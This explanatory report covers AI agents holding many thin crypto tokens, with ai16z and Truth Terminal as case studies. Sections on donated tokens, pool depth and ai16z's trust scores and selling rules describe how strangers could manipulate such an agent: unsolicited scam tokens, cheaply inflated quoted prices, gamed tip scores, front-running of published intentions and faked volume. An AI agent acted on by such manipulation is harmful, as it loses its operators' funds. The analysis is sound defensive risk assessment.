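# AI agents in charge of money and many illiquid crypto tokens: limits, staged authority and failures

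## Wallets, tokens and the price of selling in a thin market

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that chooses actions and carries them out. Some people and organisations, called operators, let their agents hold and trade crypto assets, which are units of value recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. An agent may hold hundreds of small tokens, most of them rarely traded. Its operator has to decide how much the agent may do without a person's approval and has to know what the tokens would fetch if the agent sold them. Many operators give an agent staged authority, starting with small caps on what it may move or trade and raising them as its record allows. How much protection those caps give depends on how wallets work and how prices form in thin markets.

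Many blockchain agents never handle money. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) sorted blockchain agents by the kind of input they take. A conversational agent only reads data, to answer questions about balances and prices. An instruction-following agent turns a command such as "swap this for that" into a transaction. A goal-directed agent is given an aim, such as a better return on a portfolio, and plans and executes trades over days or weeks to reach it. The paper described this last kind as still largely experimental.

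### Keys and what they unlock

Whoever knows the secret number called a private key can control the crypto assets in an account. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, an account is a pair of keys, according to the Ethereum project's *Holding the keys to your digital future*. The public key yields the address that other people can send assets to, and the private key signs transactions. A wallet is only a tool for using the keys, and the assets stay on the ledger. The network checks that the signature is valid but cannot check who or what produced it.

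Most wallets also give the owner a recovery phrase, a list of ordinary words that can restore every account in the wallet. Anyone who obtains the phrase can drain those accounts, according to the Ethereum project's *Ethereum security and scam prevention*. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts this with the access keys of ordinary web services, which a provider can restrict to certain functions. A private key is a bearer asset, so whoever holds it can spend the funds. An agent that trades on its own needs either the key or a service that signs on its behalf. Romandini and colleagues note that access to users' private keys makes the agent a target for attackers.

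A mistaken transfer is as final as a theft, because no company or official can reverse a confirmed Ethereum transfer. The Ethereum project's *Frequently asked questions* offers someone who has paid the wrong address little beyond asking the recipient to return the money. Before confirmation, the sender can sometimes replace a pending transaction with an empty one, but that window may last only seconds. The finality is deliberate. Because nobody can rewrite the ledger, participants can trust it without trusting each other. For Algithami, the central difficulty for agents is that a language model can give different outputs for the same input, and the ledger makes each output permanent.

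The word "authority" covers four separate powers, and an operator can grant each without the next.

The most limited authority an agent can have is to propose trades. The agent works out what to sell and at what price, and a person signs or declines. A bad proposal loses no money unless someone approves it, but a person who has to approve hundreds of small trades a day may stop reading them.

At the next stage, the agent can exchange one asset for another without asking for approval, but the proceeds must return to the same account. A program or signing service outside the agent enforces the rules, which might include a cap per trade and an allowlist of the only tokens, addresses or programs the agent may deal with. The agent can still lose money by trading badly.

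Withdrawing means sending assets to an address outside the approved set. A wrong digit or a successful deception can then lose the whole balance in a single transfer. Permission to trade can also grant this power without anyone noticing. To trade through a smart contract (a program on the blockchain), an account often has to let the contract take tokens from it, and *Ethereum security and scam prevention* warns that an unlimited permission could let the contract drain the wallet.

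The power to change the limits includes all the others, because an agent that has it can raise its own cap and edit its own allowlist. In an ordinary account, the private key alone confers all four powers, so an operator who wants to separate them must keep that key away from the agent.

### Tokens that anyone can make

Many of the small tokens that agents hold are memecoins, which take their theme from an internet joke, character or trend. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described them in the *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, which National Law Review's *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Meme Coins* (2025) dates to 27 February 2025. Memecoins have little or no use, and their value comes mainly from demand and speculation, so the staff compared them to collectibles. In the staff's view, the memecoins they described are not securities, so buyers lack the protection of federal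 securities law, but the statement has no legal force.

The supply of new tokens is practically unlimited, because anyone can create one for a few dollars on Pump.fun, a website that runs on the Solana blockchain. Marino, Naviglio and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*, counted 655,770 new tokens there in September 2025, from 243,123 creator addresses. The site first sells each token along a preset price curve. Once buyers have put in about 85 SOL (Solana's own currency), the token "graduates" to an ordinary market. Only 4,338 of the tokens graduated, which works out to 0.66 per cent, although the paper gives 0.63.

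Some tokens are designed to cheat their buyers. Marino and colleagues describe "honeypots", tokens whose program stops holders from selling. A honeypot can show a healthy price even though its holders can't sell at any price. In earlier work on Uniswap, a large exchange program on Ethereum, they classified about 88 per cent of the tokens launched on its second version in late 2024 as manipulation schemes.

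Anyone can send a token to a wallet without the owner's consent, according to the wallet maker Phantom. On Solana, a wallet needs a small ledger account for each kind of token. According to Solana's *Create token account*, the person who pays to open that account need not own the wallet, so a stranger can open one for an agent's wallet and send tokens to it. Phantom describes most unsolicited tokens as scams meant to lure the owner to a website or into approving a harmful transaction, and says most have no real value. An agent that counts everything in its wallet as wealth, or treats an unexpected token as a reason to trade, gives strangers partial control over its accounts.

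### What a pool pays

Small tokens seldom have many buyers waiting with bids. They trade instead against a liquidity pool, a program that holds two assets, quotes a price and trades with anyone. Anyone can open a pool for any pair of tokens (*An Empirical Study of Market Inefficiencies in Uniswap and SushiSwap*, 2022). The people who deposit the assets earn a fee on each trade.

The commonest design is the constant-product pool. Suppose it holds x tokens and y dollars (in practice, usually another crypto asset). Its quoted price is y/x dollars per token. Leaving fees aside, the pool accepts a trade only if the product of its two reserves comes out unchanged. A holder who sells d tokens adds them to the pool and takes out r dollars, so

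(x + d)(y − r) = xy

and therefore

r = y − xy/(x + d) = y·d/(x + d).

The same formula, in different notation, appears in Conrad, Méroué and Vinciguerra (2023), in *About constant-product automated market makers*, and in most of the literature on these pools.

For example, a pool of 10 million tokens and $100,000 quotes a price of $0.01 per token. Another 10 million tokens held outside the pool have a quoted value, the number of tokens times the latest price, of $100,000. Their realisable value is what the holder would get by selling them all. With d and x both at 10 million, that is $100,000 × 10/(10 + 10) = $50,000, half of the pool's dollars. After the sale the pool holds 20 million tokens and $50,000, and its quoted price has fallen 75 per cent to $0.0025. A person who sold tokens that the agent Lobstar Wilde had transferred by mistake received less than their quoted value for this reason.

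Baude, Challet and Muni Toke (2026), in *Optimal execution on Uniswap v2/v3 under transient price impact*, give the general expressions. If p is the price before the sale, the seller receives on average p/(1 + d/x) per token, and the pool afterwards quotes p/(1 + d/x)². The square is why the price falls by 75 per cent when the seller loses 50. Price impact, the change in price caused by one's own trade, depends only on the size of the sale relative to the pool's token reserve. In the example pool it grows like this:

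| Tokens sold | Quoted value | Dollars received | Share of quoted value | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $990 | 99% | 2% |
| 1 million | $10,000 | $9,091 | 91% | 17% |
| 5 million | $50,000 | $33,333 | 67% | 56% |
| 10 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | 50% | 75% |
| 90 million | $900,000 | $90,000 | 10% | 99% |

The holder's proceeds never reach the $100,000 in the pool, no matter how many tokens they sell. Angeris, Kao and colleagues (2019) prove in *An analysis of Uniswap markets* that trading alone cannot empty a pool of this kind.

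The gap depends on the size of each holding relative to its own pool, not on the number of different tokens alone. A treasury with $1,000 in each of 100 tokens, every one with a pool like the example's, could sell everything for about $99,000 before fees. If the treasury held the same $100,000 in just one of those tokens, it would lose half of it by selling. Thin tokens, where an ordinary sale moves the price, have small pools.

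The quoted value of a newly graduated Pump.fun token can far exceed what its holders would get by selling. According to Marino and colleagues, such a token has a total supply of 1 billion, and its new pool starts with 85 SOL and 206.9 million tokens. The other 793.1 million tokens have a quoted value of about 326 SOL, but if their holders sold all of them into the pool, they would receive about 67 SOL, ignoring fees. They would recover about 21 per cent of the quoted value, which equals the pool's share of the total supply. The same is true of any constant-product pool if all the tokens outside it are sold into it.

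Purchases raise the price, and can add more to a treasury's quoted value than they cost. *Option Pricing on Automated Market Maker Tokens* (2026) gives an example in which a buyer who adds 10 per cent to one side of a pool raises the price by 21 per cent. In the pool above, a $10,000 purchase would lift the quoted value of the outside holding by $21,000, but the amount the holder could get by selling would rise by only about $7,600. Angeris and colleagues find that the cost of moving a pool's price by a given proportion grows in line with its reserves, so small pools cost less to move.

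In an extreme case, a stranger can make an agent's wallet look far richer than it is. Someone creates a token, opens a pool with $100 and 1 million tokens, and sends 1 billion more to the wallet. At the quoted price of $0.0001, the gift appears to be worth $100,000, but the agent could sell it for at most $99.90. If the agent instead mistook the token for a promising asset and spent $50,000 buying more, the creator could then sell 1 million tokens they had held back into the same pool for almost exactly $50,000. The agent would have made only permitted trades. Without an allowlist or some test of a pool's depth, permission to trade can allow most of the losses that permission to withdraw would.

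### Selling in parts

Splitting a large sale into smaller ones brings in nothing extra in a constant-product pool with no other activity. If the holder of 10 million tokens sells half of them, the pool pays $33,333 and then contains 15 million tokens and $66,667. Selling the second half brings in $16,667, for a total of $50,000, the same as from a single sale. Conrad and colleagues prove the general case. The dollars left in the pool always equal xy divided by the number of tokens in it, so the final state depends on how many tokens are sold in total, not on how many sales there are.

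Fees make splitting slightly worse. Angeris and colleagues show that when any fee is left in the pool, two immediate trades return less than one trade of the same total size. At Uniswap's usual 0.3 per cent fee, the loss in this example is about $12.50 on a sale of nearly $50,000.

Waiting between sales can help, but only if other people add money to the pool in the meantime. If buyers put in $33,333 after the first half of the sale, restoring the pool's original reserves, the second half would also bring $33,333, and the total would rise to $66,667. If nobody bought but depositors doubled both reserves at the new price, the second half would bring $19,048 instead of $16,667.

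Baude and colleagues model a price that recovers gradually after each sale and derive the schedule with the highest expected proceeds. Recovery is plausible for a token that also trades on a large exchange elsewhere, because when the pool's price drops below the outside price, traders buy from the pool and sell outside until the two prices match. A thin token may trade only in its pool, with no outside price to pull it back up. The model also assumes that depositors leave their assets in the pool, and its closed-form schedules rely on an approximation that holds when each trade is small relative to the pool. For a holding as large as the pool, the approximation is less reliable unless the seller splits the holding into very small trades, which gives other holders time to sell first.

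In newer pools, such as those in the third version of Uniswap, depositors can confine their money to a chosen price range, so the depth changes as the price moves. A sale that reaches a range with little money in it can move the price far more than the simple formula predicts. To know what a holding would fetch, an operator needs a quote from the pool for the full amount.

### Slippage limits and private sales

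Other people's trades can move the price after an agent receives a quote and before the network executes its trade. A slippage limit sets the worst price, relative to the quote, at which the trade may still go through. The agent sets this limit by submitting a minimum output with its order. If the pool would pay less, the transaction "reverts", so the swap does not happen and the tokens stay where they were. Uniswap's *Swaps* describes a second safeguard, a deadline after which a pending order fails instead of executing in a changed market.

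None of this protects a holder from the price impact of their own sale, because the limit is calculated from a quote that already includes that impact. Raydium's *Slippage and price impact*, from an exchange on Solana, defines the minimum output as the quoted output times one minus the tolerance. For the 10 million tokens above, the quote is $50,000 and a strict-looking tolerance of 0.5 per cent sets a minimum of $49,750, so the sale goes through even though it gives up half of the tokens' value at the pre-sale price. Cosmos' *Understanding quote quality metrics* gives the same warning about large swaps in pools with little liquidity.

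Websites for human traders often warn of high price impact before the user confirms a trade. An agent that calls the exchange program directly gets no such warning unless its operator has built one in.

The tolerance is especially hard to set for thin tokens. Raydium advises that volatile memecoin pairs often need 3 to 5 per cent to execute reliably. But a loose tolerance exposes the seller to a sandwich attack, in which a bot spots the pending sale, sells the same token just before it, lets the victim sell at the depressed price and then buys the token back for less. On a $50,000 quote, a 5 per cent tolerance puts up to $2,500 at risk. Raydium's software can also set the tolerance automatically, at about twice the price impact or 0.5 per cent, whichever is larger. For the sale of 1 million tokens in the table, that rule would accept about a third less than the quote.

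A cap on price impact does the job that people often expect of a slippage limit. The formula for the price after a sale can be turned round, as Conrad and colleagues do, to give the largest sale that lowers the price by no more than a chosen fraction s:

d = x(1/√(1 − s) − 1).

With s at 5 per cent, the holder in the example can sell about 260,000 tokens, under 3 per cent of the holding, for about $2,530 and must then wait for buyers. The cap prevents a disastrous sale but leaves nearly everything unsold. That may suit an agent with no urgent need of cash, but not an operator with bills to pay.

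The holder can instead sell outside the pool, in a private, or over-the-counter, sale, by agreeing with a buyer on a price for the whole block. In the example, any price above half a cent per token would beat the pool's $50,000, and the sale itself would not move the pool's price. The buyer also knows how little the pool would pay and will face the same difficulty selling later, so a discount to the quoted price is normal and may be steep. Some tokens may have no buyer for a large block.

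Private sales are also risky because crypto transfers are final. Whoever sends first may get nothing in return, unless both sides use an escrow or a program that exchanges the two payments in a single transaction. An agent that sells a block of tokens to a chosen buyer also normally has to send them outside its fenced account. A private sale may get the best price for a large holding of a thinly traded token, but it tends to require permission to withdraw, which a cautious operator grants last.

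## ai16z: an AI fund manager and its hundreds of donated tokens

On 24 October 2024 Shaw Walters, a programmer who called himself Shaw, launched ai16z, an investment fund that he planned to have an AI agent manage. The agent, AI Marc, imitated the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The fund's name played on a16z, short for his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which had no part in the project. Walters raised the money on Daos.fun, a website where anyone could sell tokens in a new fund and trade with the proceeds for a fixed term. ai16z's term was one year, according to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024). If the fund did well, holders could redeem their tokens for its assets, or sell them if the market price was higher.

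Andreessen mentioned the fund on social media, and within three days of the launch all the ai16z tokens together had a market value of $96.6 million. The treasury held only about $1 million, mostly in degenai, the token of another agent that Shaw had built. Protos' *Marc Andreessen's crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported that the fund's "assets" then fell from about $96 million to $37 million, but those figures track the market value of ai16z's own tokens, not the treasury.

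Other projects donated much of the fund's holdings. Shaw's team had published Eliza, free software for building agents that post on social media and, with the right add-ons, trade crypto. Projects built on Eliza customarily gave the fund 10 per cent of their tokens, though gifts varied in size. According to a contributor's notes on the first week at ai16z, the makers of an unofficial AI Marc coin sent 4.2 per cent. CoinDesk (2024) reported in November that the creators of a new token called ELIZA had pledged the treasury a share. Decrypt, a crypto news site, reported in 2024 that the fund held over $10 million in hundreds of assets.

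Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), two of whom work at the investment firm Pantera Capital, tracked the treasury's public wallet in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* and put its peak value at $22.96 million. Its largest holdings were degenai, a token called fxn and ai16z itself. All these totals are quoted values, which for donated tokens of this kind can be well above what a sale would bring. For example, if a token has just graduated from Pump.fun with the pool that Marino and colleagues describe, a tenth of its supply has a quoted value of about 41 SOL. Selling that tenth all at once would bring in about 28 SOL and cut the price by 55 per cent for everyone else, including the donors.

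The fund's partners thought the treasury could not easily realise value from donated tokens, according to *chat_2024-12-22* (2024), a summary of their online discussion. The previous day, they had discussed depositing the tokens in liquidity pools to earn fees instead of selling them (*chat 2024 12 21*, 2024). *feedback discord* contains a warning that selling treasury tokens "looks bad".

### Trust scores before custody

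In a public audio discussion on 27 October 2024, the developers said they would build and test the agent, then let it trade in simulation, and finally let it execute real trades, starting with basic ones. This three-phase plan is a simple form of staged authority, in which the agent could make no real trades until the last phase. The published notes don't include a standard that the agent had to meet before moving to the next phase.

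Simulated trading was meant to teach AI Marc whose advice to follow. Members would recommend a token and state how confident they were. The agent would calculate how much it would have made by following the tip, and raise or lower that member's trust score accordingly. elizaOS's *Marc AIndreeson*, an undated planning document from the project under its later name, calls this a "marketplace of trust". Scores would range from 0 to 1, and a public leaderboard would show usernames and scores but no wallets. At first the system would hold no tokens and make no actual trades.

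Members needed a minimum holding of ai16z to speak to the agent, which gave more weight to advice from members with larger holdings as well as those with high scores. The launch statement presented the holding rules as protection against malicious actors. They make it expensive to flood the agent with fake members, but they also let a rich member buy influence. One early investor held about 16 per cent of all ai16z tokens before he gave most of them away.

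The planning document lists gaming and collusion among the risks, and anomaly detection and auditing among the remedies. Gaming is cheap when tokens are thinly traded. Suppose a member recommends a token whose pool holds $100,000, then buys $10,000 of it, raising the quoted price by 21 per cent. If the simulation values the tip at the quoted price, it will score the tip as a good one. The member can then sell the tokens back and, if nobody else has traded in the meantime, lose only about $60 in fees at 0.3 per cent a trade. By repeating this a few times, a member could gain the agent's trust just as the agent received real money. A simulation would be harder to game if it counted only what the agent could have got by selling its whole simulated position some time later.

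Another plan would have made the real trades easy to exploit. The Eliza project's *Frequently asked questions*, in a copy from December 2024, said that agents would publish their reasoning and degree of conviction before executing trades. This would help members check the agent's work, but it would also tell everyone what the agent was about to buy. Anyone who put $10,000 into the same $100,000 pool first would raise the agent's starting price by 21 per cent, and could then sell to it at a profit. Publishing the reasoning just after the trade would avoid this and still leave a record.

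### Selling $500 at a time

The planning document also contains rules for selling the fund's tokens. They depend mainly on how much of a token has changed hands in the past 24 hours:

- Below $500,000 of volume, the fund sold in instalments and in random order. Each sale was at most $500, and sales were at least five hours apart.
- Above $500,000, it sold only when somebody else bought, and sold a random 20 to 40 per cent of the amount of that purchase. A purchase of 1 SOL would lead to a sale of between 0.2 and 0.4 SOL.

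Seventy per cent of profits went into buying ai16z, and the fund had bought over 200,000 of those tokens when the document was written.

The first rule allows one sale of up to $500 every five hours, or $2,400 a day. At that rate the fund needs about 42 days to sell $100,000 of one token, provided that the price holds. The $500 cap is the same however small the token's market is. Selling $2,400 a day would be about 0.5% of daily trading in a token just below the volume threshold, which the market could probably absorb, but nearly half of all trading in a token that trades $5,000 a day.

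The five-hour gap between sales helps only if new buyers arrive during it. If nobody else traded, a $100,000 holding as large as the pool's token reserve would still sell for only $50,000. Each $500 sale would take more tokens than the last, so the fund would run out after 100 sales, or about three weeks.

The document doesn't specify whether the limit of one $500 sale every five hours applies to each token or to the whole fund. The rule refers to selling "that asset", which suggests a separate limit for each token. But selling in "random order" could mean that a program picked one token at a time from the list, in which case a single limit would cover them all.

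For a fund with hundreds of tokens, the two readings allow very different rates of sale. If the limit covered the whole fund, selling $10 million of tokens would take more than 11 years, and the fund could sell at most $876,000 of its low-volume tokens in its one-year life. If each of 300 tokens had its own limit, the fund could sell $720,000 a day, and could sell an evenly spread $10 million in two weeks. If the operator and the programmer read the rule differently, the operator will be wrong about the fund's maximum rate of sale by a factor of 300.

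### Trading against a known pattern

Anyone could read these rules and watch the treasury's wallet. Yu and colleagues point out that agents with public wallets are open to front-running, in which a trader anticipates an order and trades ahead of it. But with a slippage limit of 5 per cent, a sandwich attack on a $500 sale could cost the fund only $25 at most, or $120 a day for a token sold at the full rate. Selling tokens in random order also makes it harder to guess which one comes next.

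Under the rule for busier tokens, the fund always sells less than the purchase that prompted the sale, so in a simple pool the price stays above its level before that purchase. But other holders know that the fund is about to sell. After a large purchase, they can sell before the fund does and buy back at a lower price once it has finished, which gives the fund a worse price. The fund's sales under this rule have no $500 cap, so the amounts can be much larger.

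The sharp change at $500,000 of volume is a more serious weakness. The fund sells at most $2,400 of a token a day just below that threshold, but between $50,000 and $100,000 a day just above it if half of the volume is purchases. It would then sell the $100,000 position in one or two days instead of 42. Volume is easy to fake, since a trader can buy and sell the same tokens repeatedly. At a 0.3 per cent fee, creating $500,000 of volume costs at least $1,500, and the trader gets part of that back if they also own a share of the pool. Someone who wanted to buy a lot of the token might find this worthwhile, because the fund's selling would hold down the price while they bought. A rate that rose gradually with volume, measured over several days, would reduce the gain.

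Neither rule sets a minimum price, so if a token collapsed, the fund would keep selling its instalments at whatever the pool paid. That makes sense if the donated token is worthless, but someone could also push the price down temporarily and buy from the fund at the lower price.

### A fund that buys itself

Using profits to buy ai16z supported the token's price, which pleased holders, but it also made the value of the fund's assets depend on the fund's own reputation. The planning document doesn't define profit. Because donated tokens cost the fund nothing, it might have counted almost everything it received for them as profit. If so, $350 of every $500 sale would have gone into ai16z. If the fund sold all of its hundreds of donated tokens this way, its own token would make up 70 per cent of the resulting portfolio.

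A fund's holdings of its own token add little that other holders can claim. Suppose a fund has $10 million in other assets and a tenth of its own tokens, and the market values all the tokens at $1 billion. The fund can report a treasury of $110 million, but if the outside holders redeemed their tokens, they would have only the $10 million to share. The fund could sell its own tokens to raise more, but that would push down their price.

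The market value of ai16z tokens peaked at $2.72 billion and the treasury at $22.96 million, according to Yu and colleagues, a ratio of about 118. At that ratio, a dollar spent on ai16z bought a claim to less than one cent of the fund's assets. The ratio is rough because the two peaks may not have fallen on the same day, but the launch figures from The Block give a ratio of nearly 100.

The donated tokens offered less diversification than their number suggests, because many came from the same small industry. Yu and colleagues found that the tokens of agent projects peaked within a few weeks of each other and fell by 93 per cent on average. Money from ai16z also supported degenai. According to the project's first-week recap (elizaOS, 2024), the 8 per cent "carry", a fund manager's share of profits, was set aside to buy degenai. When interest in AI agents faded, the fund's own token and many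 of its other holdings could lose value together.

### Three hundred small risks

Even with good rules, an agent that holds many tokens has many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it has a 0.1 per cent chance each day of mishandling any given token, for example by misreading the price or selling to a fake pool. With one token, it would make an error about once in three years. With 300 tokens, the chance of a day without errors is 0.999^300, or about 74 per cent. The agent would therefore make at least one error on about 26 per cent of days, and around 110 errors a year on average. To reduce that to 1 per cent of days, its daily chance of mishandling each token would have to be no more than about 1 in 30,000.

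Caps add up in the same way. In the table below, each token has its own $500 cap and five-hour gap:

| Tokens held | Chance of an error in a day | One capped sale of each | Maximum sales per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | $500 | $2,400 |
| 10 | 1% | $5,000 | $24,000 |
| 50 | 5% | $25,000 | $120,000 |
| 300 | 26% | $150,000 | $720,000 |

The percentages assume that errors are independent, but an agent that uses the same program and price source for every token can get them all wrong at once. If a shared fault caused errors in all 300 tokens on 0.1 per cent of days, the average number of errors would be the same as before, but the operator would see none for years and then have $150,000 of bad sales in a single round. A $500 cap on each token offers little protection against that, so the operator also needs a cap on the whole portfolio.

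In January 2025, a donor to ai16z mistakenly sent TRADRAI tokens to the wallet of the fund's creator instead of the treasury, according to a chat summary from elizaOS (2025). The tokens were then exchanged for SOL, and a team member had to investigate by hand. It is unclear from the summary who or what made the exchange, but a program that sells every token it receives would produce this result without breaking any limit on trade size.

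### Who made the trades

Real sales took place, but none of the project's published accounts records AI Marc taking charge of the treasury. Protos reported in October 2024 that people ran every fund on Daos.fun, including ai16z, and that the site was careful never to claim that an AI controlled the money. Shaw ran ai16z. The plan then was for AI Marc to trade "in the near future", so the report was consistent with the project's schedule but not with the fund's claim to be "fully managed" by the agent.

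The agent carried out its first token swap in early November, on a test wallet, according to elizaOS's *ai16z Recap* (2024). According to the project's FAQ in December, humans would still influence the agents' decisions "for now". Lightspeed's newsletter *Back to school* described the assets as "set to be traded" by the AI.

In January 2025 the project changed its name to elizaOS after Andreessen Horowitz objected to the old one. Its new website, *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents*, claimed more than $25 million under management and said AI agents were already trading with those assets. Further down the page, the team listed the "autonomous investor" among the things it was still working on.

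Days later a person, Shaw, made the most controversial sales on record. He sold tokens that partner projects had donated, including degenai and one called Naval, according to a chat summary for 30 January from elizaOS (2025). He called this an emergency measure to protect the ai16z token and pay for development, which cost $3 million a year. He had excluded some tokens based on certain criteria, according to the previous day's summary from elizaOS (2025). Other members objected that he owed the partner projects more openness. He replied that the fund had received the tokens as gifts and should be free to sell them.

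Sales within the published limits could not easily have met that need. Selling one kind of token at the full rate would bring in $876,000 a year, so the fund would have had to sell four kinds at that rate, all year and at steady prices, to cover the development budget. The founder could bypass any slow schedule when the project needed money, because he had access to the tokens himself and a cap on the agent did not restrain him.

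The selling rules don't prove that an AI was trading either, because a short conventional program could pick tokens at random and sell $500 of each without a language model. Yu and colleagues class ai16z among the few projects that actively traded pooled funds, but could not verify whether software or a person had started the transactions. A wallet's history shows what it sold and when, but not who or what started the sale. Using the Eliza software doesn't prove that an agent trades, because trading is an optional add-on and outsiders can't inspect how a particular agent is set up. The Eliza team, which had announced an AI fund manager, told the researchers in an interview that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

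The third phase seems never to have happened as the project had announced. Some automatic selling probably took place, under fixed rules that left the agent little to decide.

### The end of the fund

The ai16z token peaked in early January 2025 and had lost 92 per cent of its value by March, according to the investors' lawsuit described below. A holding of 200,000 tokens, about what the fund had bought by the time of the planning document, would have fallen from a quoted value of $494,000 to about $40,000. Yu and colleagues examined 323,320 wallets that had held the token and found that two-thirds had lost money. The median wallet lost $3.93, while the most profitable made $158.2 million.

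On 30 November 2025 the treasury's wallet held $138,957, less than 1 per cent of its peak. The low balance doesn't show how much the fund sold, moved elsewhere or lost as prices fell. The fund had also promised in its FAQ to distribute the donated tokens among holders on 24 October 2025, which would have emptied the wallet. Yu and colleagues calculate that the treasury had made a large profit by the end of February 2026, but some of that profit may exist only on paper. Their method can show a profit when the wallet is nearly empty because it counts every token that enters as a purchase at that day's price and every token that leaves as a sale. It therefore can't distinguish a sale from a transfer to another wallet, and it ignores price impact.

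That autumn the project replaced the ai16z token with elizaOS. The Block's *Eliza Labs migrating from 'experimental' ai16z token to elizaOS* (2025) reported that holders received six new tokens for each old one. But the total supply grew tenfold, from 1.1 billion to 11 billion, so existing holders ended up with 60 per cent of it. Bankless described the other 40 per cent as going into a "Generative Treasury" that autonomous agents would manage entirely, while investors who later sued claimed that it went to insiders, including private investors and the team.

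Their class action reached a federal court in New York in April 2026. According to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, the complaint accused Walters, his company Eliza Labs and others of deceptive marketing and of diluting holders' stakes through the swap. It also alleged that people had operated the supposedly autonomous agent, but no court ruled on that. In August, The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reported that Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project couldn't afford to fight it. He said the team had settled by handing over the remaining treasury and all its other money. He also said that the foundation behind the project was closing, that the software would continue without a token, and that he would never again launch one connected with Eliza.

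Castro (2026), in *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement*, found no public filing of the settlement terms as of 5 August, so the amount that investors will recover is unknown. In the announcement, Walters defended himself by saying he had once had "$25m in my wallet" and could have sold it all. He may have meant his own money or the fund's, since the website had claimed about the same sum for the fund. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the token's remaining market value at about $305,000, but this may exclude the newer elizaOS tokens because the headline names only ai16z.

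## Truth Terminal: a chatbot's fortune held by people

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X, also received hundreds of donated tokens in late 2024, but its operator never claimed that it traded them. Andy Ayrey, an artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, built it by further training Meta's language model Llama on transcripts of his conversations with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Walker (2025), in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, dates its first post to 17 June 2024. Many of its posts were about Goatse, an obscene picture from the early internet, and a mock religion that two chatbots had made up about it in one of Ayrey's experiments.

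### From a grant to 500 tokens

In July 2024 Marc Andreessen, the investor whose name ai16z later borrowed, exchanged messages with the bot on X. In its posts, the bot asked for money for hardware, technical support and a "stipend" for Ayrey. Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin with no conditions.

MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* reports that when Andreessen asked for an address to send the payment to, the bot made one up, and Ayrey had to create a real wallet and correct the post. Wallet software would probably have rejected the invented address, because a bitcoin address contains check characters that a random string almost never matches, though the article claims that money sent there would have vanished. Even if the payment had gone through, the bot couldn't have spent the money, because making up an address doesn't produce the private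 key for it.

On 10 October 2024, an anonymous account replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a new memecoin that an anonymous developer had created (Horowitz and Andreessen, *Truth Terminal*, 2024). Ayrey asked the model several times whether it endorsed the token, then approved a post in which it did. Another X user prompted the bot to set up a Solana wallet, and people sent it about 1.93 million GOAT. A month later, GOAT's total market value was more than $1 billion.

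GOAT made the bot famous but never accounted for much of its later fortune. GOAT was launched on Pump.fun, where each token has a supply of 1 billion, so the bot's 1.93 million came to about 0.2 per cent. The journalist Blake Dodge of the news site Pirate Wires puts GOAT's peak market value at $1.3 billion, which would make that stake worth about $2.5 million. The rest of the fortune was in other tokens. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* reports that the wallet held more than 300 kinds by late October, most of them without any real value. The article compares the wallet to a billboard, because anyone who sends a token there advertises it to everyone watching.

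One of these gifts briefly overtook GOAT. Fans searched the old chatbot conversations and found an outline for a memecoin called SCOOP, with half of the supply reserved for its imagined founder. Somebody created the token and sent that share to Truth Terminal. The gift was quoted at over $7 million in the morning and $4.4 million later that day. Even if a single constant-product pool had held every other SCOOP token, selling the bot's half would have brought in at most half of its quoted value, because the sale would have doubled the pool's SCOOP reserve.

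### Seven valuations

Published totals for the bot's holdings run from $656,000 to $66 million. Arkham, a company that tracks wallets on public ledgers, gives the lowest in *Terminal Of Truths* (2024). IQ.wiki's encyclopedia entry *Andy Ayrey* and reports by CoinGape and Index.vn (*AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in Bitcoin*) give higher figures as gifts arrived and prices rose. Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* values what was left after a large private sale.

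| Date | Source | Quoted value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Arkham | $656,000 | One Solana wallet, $635,000 of it in GOAT |
| By 22 October 2024 | IQ.wiki | Over $832,000 | The bot's holdings, including 1.93 million GOAT |
| October 2024 | CoinGape | $3.5 million | The bot's existing wallet |
| About the end of 2024 | Index.vn | About $40 million | The bot's wallet |
| 23 January 2025 | Vasileva | $43 million | The bot's new wallet, after the sale |
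| Peak, 2025 | Walker | About $50 million | The bot's "crypto wallet" |
| Peak, early 2025 | Walker | Over $66 million | "The AI's crypto holdings", wallets unspecified |

The first two figures differ mainly because the price of GOAT rose from about $0.33 to $0.43. Neither figure appears to include Ayrey's own tokens. On 21 October he disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, all received as gifts and worth about $540,000 at the higher price.

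Walker doesn't explain the $16 million gap between his two peaks. He reports that people sent memecoins to Ayrey's wallets as well as the bot's, so the larger figure may combine them. Ayrey's disclosed holding of GOAT is far too small to account for the gap, though he may have received other tokens. The private sale is a simpler explanation. It removed 15 million units of the memecoin Fartcoin, worth about $21.8 million at the price two days later. Adding that to the $43 million gives about $65 million, so the $66 million may be the value of the bot's own wallet just before the sale.

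More than half of the $43 million was a single gift of a token called BORI, with a quoted value of over $25 million. Another $7.4 million was leftover Fartcoin, and about $1.6 million was GOAT. That leaves at most $9 million for the other 500 or so tokens, an average of about $18,000 each.

The $25 million figure for BORI may be wrong. Vasileva gives the holding as 90,000 tokens, which implies a price of about $278 each. The same article reports 5.1 billion Fartcoin, though its own price and total imply 5.1 million. Even if the BORI figure is right, a sale might have raised far less. Vasileva writes that nobody could readily sell the donated tokens "without essentially killing the projects". If BORI's pool had held $1 million, for example, the whole gift would have sold for about $960,000.

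### Who could spend the money

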